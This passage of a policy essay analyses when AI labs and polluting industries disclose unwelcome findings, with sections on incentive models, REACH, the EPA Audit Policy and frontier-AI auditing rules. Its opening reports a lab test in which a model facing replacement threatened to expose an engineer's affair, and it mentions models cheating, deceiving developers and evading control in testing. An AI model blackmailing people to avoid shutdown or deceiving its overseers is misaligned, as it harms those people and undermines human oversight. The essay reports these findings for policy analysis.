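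Labs also report their models' misbehaviour in system cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test at an invented company, where the model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. The scenario gave it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not show how often it would behave like this in ordinary use. Anthropic published the result months before California passed SB 53.

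### When a lab gains by publishing

A lab's choice can be written as a small calculation. Let P be what publishing costs the lab, for example through lawsuits that quote the finding, and B what the lab gains from it, such as credit for a repair or a reputation for honesty. If the lab stays silent, there is a chance d that the finding comes out anyway, and hiding it then costs the lab H. The lab gains by publishing if

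B + d·H > P

Suppose publishing a finding costs a lab $20 million (P) and being caught hiding it costs $100 million (H). If publishing brings no benefit, the lab should publish only when the chance of being caught is above 20%. If it can also announce a fix that earns it $15 million in goodwill, a chance above 5% is enough. A law that punishes silence raises H. A company known for candour may gain more from publishing and lose more if it is caught hiding something.

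The table compares the cases on three of these points. "Reportedly" marks claims by employees or unnamed sources.

| Finding | Did a law clearly require publication? | Did the lab announce a remedy? | Could outsiders find it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risks to investors | Yes | No | Partly | Published |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes | Published |
| OpenAI's losses of control in testing | No | For some | For some | 27 of more than 80 disclosed, California alleges |
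| ChatGPT users in distress | No | Yes | Partly | Published |
| Google's training error | No | Yes | Probably not | Published |
| AI's harm to the economy | No | No | Partly | OpenAI reportedly held back |
| Gemini's weaknesses compared with rivals | No | Unknown | Yes | Google DeepMind reportedly held back |

Whether a lab has a remedy for a problem is the best single predictor of whether it will voluntarily publish findings about it. OpenAI announced new safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced a better model alongside the distress figures. Google's remedy was to keep the penalty away from the model's reasoning. OpenAI had no comparable remedy for job losses. Kwon's message to staff, which links publishing problems with building solutions, supports this explanation.

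The comparison can't include findings that labs buried and nobody leaked, which weakens the evidence for this pattern. Having a remedy may also affect when a lab publishes a finding, rather than whether it does. The dates on which labs first recorded each problem internally would show how long they waited.

The risk of discovery explains why OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so it could hardly have kept it secret. But that risk does not explain Google's disclosure, or why DeepMind would reportedly block comparisons that outsiders could make by testing the public models. Perhaps an unfavorable comparison is more embarrassing when the company publishes it.

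Reputation may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have treated research on AI and jobs differently, even though they face much the same law. Anthropic publishes its Economic Index reports, and its leaders often warn about lost jobs, while OpenAI reportedly became cautious about such research. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on warning about AI, so it may have more to gain from publishing. However, the Economic Index reports are less damaging than a count of the jobs lost to AI would be.

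Only some of the legal actions of 2026 discourage candour. The nonprofits' suit raises the penalty for alarming forecasts (P). Lawsuits over concealment, such as California's and Florida's, raise the penalty for hiding bad news (H), and the FTC's demands make hidden findings more likely to come out (d). In October the federal government's AI task force announced that all companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. Labs may respond by predicting disaster less often and disclosing more of their incidents. But, as in the earlier model, stronger penalties for hiding results can also discourage testing, and counts of published papers, like those by Strauss and colleagues, would not reveal the missing research.

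Most of this pressure comes from enforcement of existing laws, so even a clear change in what labs publish would not show that they feared new rules. A change in reporting after a bill advanced in Congress but before it became law would be stronger evidence that the threat of regulation had an effect.

### Predictions through 2028

If what labs publish depends mainly on whether they have a remedy and how likely the problem is to be discovered, they will probably continue to publish misbehaviour that they catch in testing and become more open about incidents that affect outsiders. They will probably remain reluctant to publish evidence that a successful product harms people if the lab has no remedy. The probabilities below are based on judgement.

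| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a system card with every new top model, and each card describes some cheating, deception or sabotage in testing | December 31, 2027 | 80% | A top model released without a card, or with a card that reports no such behaviour |
| At least two of these three labs publish a count of their loss-of-control incidents at least twice a year | December 31, 2027 | 55% | Fewer than two labs doing so |
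| Anthropic's annual reports for 2026 and 2027 both warn investors of catastrophic or existential risk | April 30, 2028 | 95% | Either report leaving the warning out |
| No frontier lab publishes a randomised experiment showing that its current chatbot makes users lonelier or more dependent, unless it announces a remedy at the same time | December 31, 2028 | 85% | One such experiment published without a remedy |
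| OpenAI publishes no estimate of how many jobs its own products have eliminated | December 31, 2028 | 85% | An official estimate from the company |
| Court or agency papers reveal a finished study, by a frontier lab, of harm from its own AI that it had kept from the public | December 31, 2028 | 65% | No such study made public through these papers |

The prediction about randomised experiments is the hardest test of the idea that labs wait until they have a remedy before publishing evidence of harm. If a lab published clear evidence that its chatbot made people lonelier, while admitting it did not yet know how to fix the problem, that would be strong evidence against the idea. The absence of such a study would be weaker evidence for it, because the labs might never have run the experiment.

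The first prediction could come true partly because of SB 53's reporting requirement. That requirement often wouldn't cover cheating on an ordinary programming task, so published details of such cheating would be better evidence that labs disclose findings voluntarily.

The last prediction depends on how the lawsuits end. It could fail even if a lab withheld a study, because the companies might settle early or judges might seal the documents, keeping the study secret past 2028.

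## Rules that lead companies to study unwelcome questions

Heavier penalties for hiding bad results can discourage testing, so governments that want more research have tried other approaches. Some require companies to test products before selling them, and some reduce the penalty for companies that report their own problems. Others let outsiders choose the research or examine what the company knows.

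### Testing before sale: the EU's chemicals law

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it before selling it, and larger quantities require more safety data. In case A of the earlier model, the tent-spray firm preferred not to test its solvent because an untested solvent would probably stay on sale. Under REACH, the firm could not legally sell a solvent without the required data, so not testing would cost it at least as much as the limit it feared.

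To spare animals, REACH lets companies skip a test by arguing that it is unnecessary or by relying on existing data, including data on similar chemicals. Some of these arguments are good, but a company can also use this rule to avoid an unwelcome question.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the country's environment agency checked 1,814 registration files on chemicals sold in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year for eight kinds of required information, such as long-term effects on health. For each kind, on average, about a third of the files met the requirements, a third lacked important data, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion on the rest. For chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) reports that 45% of the entries complied on average and 24% did not. The failure rate ranged from 9% to 46%, depending on the kind of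 information.

Weak checking helps to explain the gaps. REACH originally required the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to check only 5% of the files in each quantity band. Suppose the tent-spray firm leaves out the lung test. If ECHA does not check the file, the firm's expected cost is $10 million, as in case A. If ECHA does check, it orders the test, and the expected cost rises to $27.4 million, the same as if the firm had tested voluntarily. The firm therefore never gains by testing first if the only consequence of a gap is an order to fill it. With a 5% chance of a check, leaving the gap costs about $10.9 million on average, so the firm would test voluntarily only if the fine for a gap were above about $330 million. The EU has since raised the minimum share of checks to 20%, which lowers that threshold to about $70 million.

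ECHA now checks more files. Between 2021 and 2025 it examined over 10,000 and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five-year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026). Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that 214 checks that year led to 208 requests for data. That rate probably overstates how often files lack data, since an agency with limited staff has reason to pick files that look incomplete. ECHA judged 70% of the replies it received in 2025 sufficient.

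The quality of REACH files has improved, according to EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry. But SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists poor data and late updates among the law's continuing problems. Even so, REACH has done more to make companies produce basic data than the old American system, which accepted notices for new chemicals without any toxicity data.

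### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A company that audits its own factories may discover that it has broken the law, and the audit then becomes evidence against it. In the early 1990s several American companies, including the brewer Coors, told regulators about illegal emissions they had found themselves and were fined anyway. The EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for violations that companies find and report themselves.

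An EPA fine usually has one part for the seriousness, or "gravity", of the violation and another that takes back the money the company saved by breaking the law. According to EPA, a company can avoid the gravity part if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, corrects it, usually within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. If it meets the other conditions but finds the violation some other way, EPA cuts the gravity part by 75%. The policy offers no reduction for violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger.

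According to National Law Review, more than 10,000 organisations have used the policy since 1995, reporting violations at nearly 28,000 facilities. But in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 self-reported violations from 1994 to 1999 with those EPA had found through ordinary enforcement, and found that the self-reported ones were mostly about paperwork.

| | Reported under the Audit Policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
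|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including illegal emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount for self-reporting | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

One EPA newsletter highlighted 600 self-reported violations. Of these, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

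The structure of the fines may explain the pattern. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that reflects gravity, and p the chance that EPA finds the violation without the company's help. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), and one that stays silent expects to pay pF. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

x > 1 − p

GTE's fine would have been about $2.43 million, of which all but $52,264 was for gravity. Reporting made sense if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. If gravity makes up only 40% of the fine for a factory that avoided buying expensive pollution equipment, the factory gains by reporting only when its chance of being caught is above 60%.

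Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly because they knew how the fine was divided in only a few cases. They also suggested other explanations. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, and a company may report small violations to distract EPA from large ones. Admitting to illegal emissions can also invite private lawsuits, which EPA's discount does not cover.

The threat of inspection also seems to matter. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summarises the pair's earlier research, published in 2008, which found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if EPA had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. EPA has used this threat deliberately, writing to small steel mills to urge them to report violations before it and the states began inspecting more mills.

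*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that had used the policy with 551 that had not, but that regulators had caught breaking the law. Regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so the second group may have been inspected unusually often, which would hide an effect.

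Companies that report themselves also face fewer inspections afterwards. *Should you turn yourself in?* (2007), a study of hazardous waste, suggests that some may disclose violations for that reason. More encouragingly, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the published version of Toffel and Short's study, found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Companies that were already improving may have been more willing to make that commitment, so the policy may explain only part of the improvement.

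A large number of minor reports can also hide serious ones. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022) warned that the EPA could not be sure it was screening self-reports effectively for crimes and imminent hazards.

The Audit Policy does little to encourage research on hazards that no rule yet covers. A company that finds that a legal chemical causes cancer has not broken the law by selling it, so there is no fine for the policy to reduce. The policy could help a company that had failed to report such a finding. But section 8 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which includes the duty to report substantial risks, accounted for only 0.4% of the self-reported violations, or about 14. The amnesty of 1991–92 may already have led companies to submit many of their old studies.

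Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, proposed linking fines to how hard a company had investigated itself. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine and EPA has a 10% chance of finding it, for an expected fine of $100,000. If an internal audit leaves records that raise this chance to 25%, EPA could reduce the fine to $400,000. The expected fine would still be $100,000, so auditing would not increase it, even if the company never reported what it found. The rule would be difficult to apply because EPA would have to judge how much the audit had helped it find the violation.

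### Research that industry funds but does not choose

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. EPA and the makers of vehicles and engines each provide about half of its core funding. The sponsors can comment on its broad priorities, but a committee of independent scientists chooses the studies. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not they suit the sponsors.

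Under this arrangement, a car maker cannot stop a study because the early results look bad, and its lawyers cannot decide who reads the report. EPA was already regulating exhaust fumes, which gave companies a reason to accept these terms. In that position, which resembles case B, a reassuring study helps a company only if the regulator believes it.

The institute's best-known test came after EPA proposed limits on fine particles in the 1990s. EPA relied partly on the Harvard Six Cities study, which had found a 26% higher death rate in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. Industry groups demanded the data, and Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis, which car makers helped to pay for. In 2000 a team led by Daniel Krewski reported a difference of 28%, which strengthened the case for regulation.

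The institute has also published corrections that suited industry. In 2002 researchers it funded at Johns Hopkins University found that a setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimate of the deaths that followed a rise in particle pollution. Correcting it lowered the estimated increase in daily deaths from 0.41% to 0.27% for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air.

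However, companies that fund an independent institute can still pay for more favorable research elsewhere. In 2014 a research group funded by Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW commissioned an experiment in which monkeys breathed diesel exhaust. The Volkswagen used had software that reduced its emissions during tests. The Health Effects Institute also depends on government money, and much of the pollution it studies is in the open air, where any scientist can measure it. An institute studying the effects of chatbots would need records that only the companies hold.

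### Auditors, outside researchers and whistleblowers

Outside access makes hidden results more likely to become public and lets other people run tests that the company has avoided. How well it works depends heavily on who controls the outsiders.

Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Some factories were randomly assigned to a system in which they neither chose nor paid their auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each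 contributed.

Outside researchers often need legal protection as well as data. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying they had broken its rules on collecting data. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest online platforms to share data with approved researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social media company X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The act lets outsiders study some questions that a platform would rather avoid, but only with data the platform already has.

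Whistleblowers can reveal studies that an auditor would not know to ask for, as Frances Haugen did at Meta. But a company that expects leaks or audits may record less, as Jason Sattizahn said Meta did. Outside access is more useful alongside a duty to test, because the company then cannot protect itself by having no research for outsiders to examine.

### What exists for frontier AI in late 2026

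Rules for frontier AI include parts of all four remedies. The EU comes closest to requiring tests, because its code of practice commits the labs that sign it to assess four named risks. The code also calls for them to use independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. California's SB 53 requires labs to carry out the tests in their own safety frameworks. They don't have to use outside evaluators, but they must disclose the extent to which they did.

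SB 53 also requires labs to report certain incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, which reduces the bad publicity from reporting. It does not guarantee lower fines for labs that report themselves.

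The reportable incidents are narrowly defined. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many findings that would help a regulator anticipate problems may therefore go unreported.

The whistleblower rules in SB 53 mainly protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of these incidents. These employees can report a serious danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large labs must also let them raise concerns internally and anonymously, and must send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. The rules would do little for a researcher who found that a chatbot made lonely people more dependent,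 though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

Outside audits may soon become more common. In September 2026 several companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before there are settled standards to check the controls against. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

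Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more demanding system. Auditors would see confidential information, such as training processes and records of safety decisions, and would examine the company as a whole instead of one model at a time. The proposal grades audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

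Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping auditors independent through disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can discipline bad auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, so their claims about demand deserve careful examination, but the case for separating auditors from the companies that pay them has independent support.

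*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify labs that volunteer for scrutiny and meet a high standard of care. A certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. This would make it safer for the lab to study misuse, because its findings could no longer support such a lawsuit. But a lab that does not pay for the harm also has less reason to prevent it, so the public would depend on the certifier's standards. Ball would let several certifiers compete, which could improve their methods but could also lead them to lower their standards, and the proposal includes safeguards against lower standards.

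Independent researchers have less protection than they have asked for. In March 2024 more than 100 of them signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. Such testing can break a lab's terms of service, since a researcher may have to ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions to see whether it refuses. Protection still depends mainly on the labs' own policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. Without that condition, the safe harbours would also protect attackers who claimed to be doing research.

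Frontier AI has no close equivalent of the Health Effects Institute. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund with contributions from companies including Anthropic and Amazon. But the fund supports work on making AI behave as intended, which the labs already want. An institute that studied emotional dependence or job loss would be a better test of whether the labs will pay for research that might produce unwelcome findings.

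### Do required tests narrow the research?

The main objection to required tests is that they shift effort toward the hazards a law names and away from others. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 40 of whom study the named hazards. If the required tests raise the number needed for that work to 60 and the lab hires nobody, the number studying everything else falls from 60 to 40. If the lab hires 20 more people, that number stays at 60. The objection therefore depends on whether the lab's research budget grows, which outsiders can rarely see.

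Lists also go out of date. The EU introduced new hazard classes for chemicals in 2023, including one for substances that disrupt hormones. In June 2026, a Council of the EU document still listed updating REACH's data requirements to match these classes as a change to consider. AI changes much faster than industrial chemistry, so a fixed list of AI tests could become outdated within months.

Compliance can even help a company ignore what it knows. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath the formal procedures in Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The paper recommends that AI companies document how they deal with new risks and explain their trade-offs, as well as completing a set of checks. A company could treat this documentation as a formality too, unless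 someone outside the company reads it critically.

Supporters of required tests can reply that without a requirement, companies often run no tests, as was the case for many new chemicals in the United States. Before SB 53 or the EU code existed, AI companies' published research had also already shifted away from problems that appear after release, so required tests cannot have started that trend.

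A law can also require companies to look for risks it doesn't list. The EU code includes a duty to search for other large-scale risks, but most labs' frameworks score low on unknown risks, which suggests that this duty will be hard to enforce. Auditors could do some of the searching if their contracts let them change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors that freedom and have them examine risks that include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

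Requiring companies to pay for research they cannot direct is probably the best protection against hazards that no law has yet named. For example, a levy of 0.1% on a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year, which independent scientists could spend on studying those hazards. Many of their studies would still depend on the lab's records, so the levy would have to come with a right of access to them.
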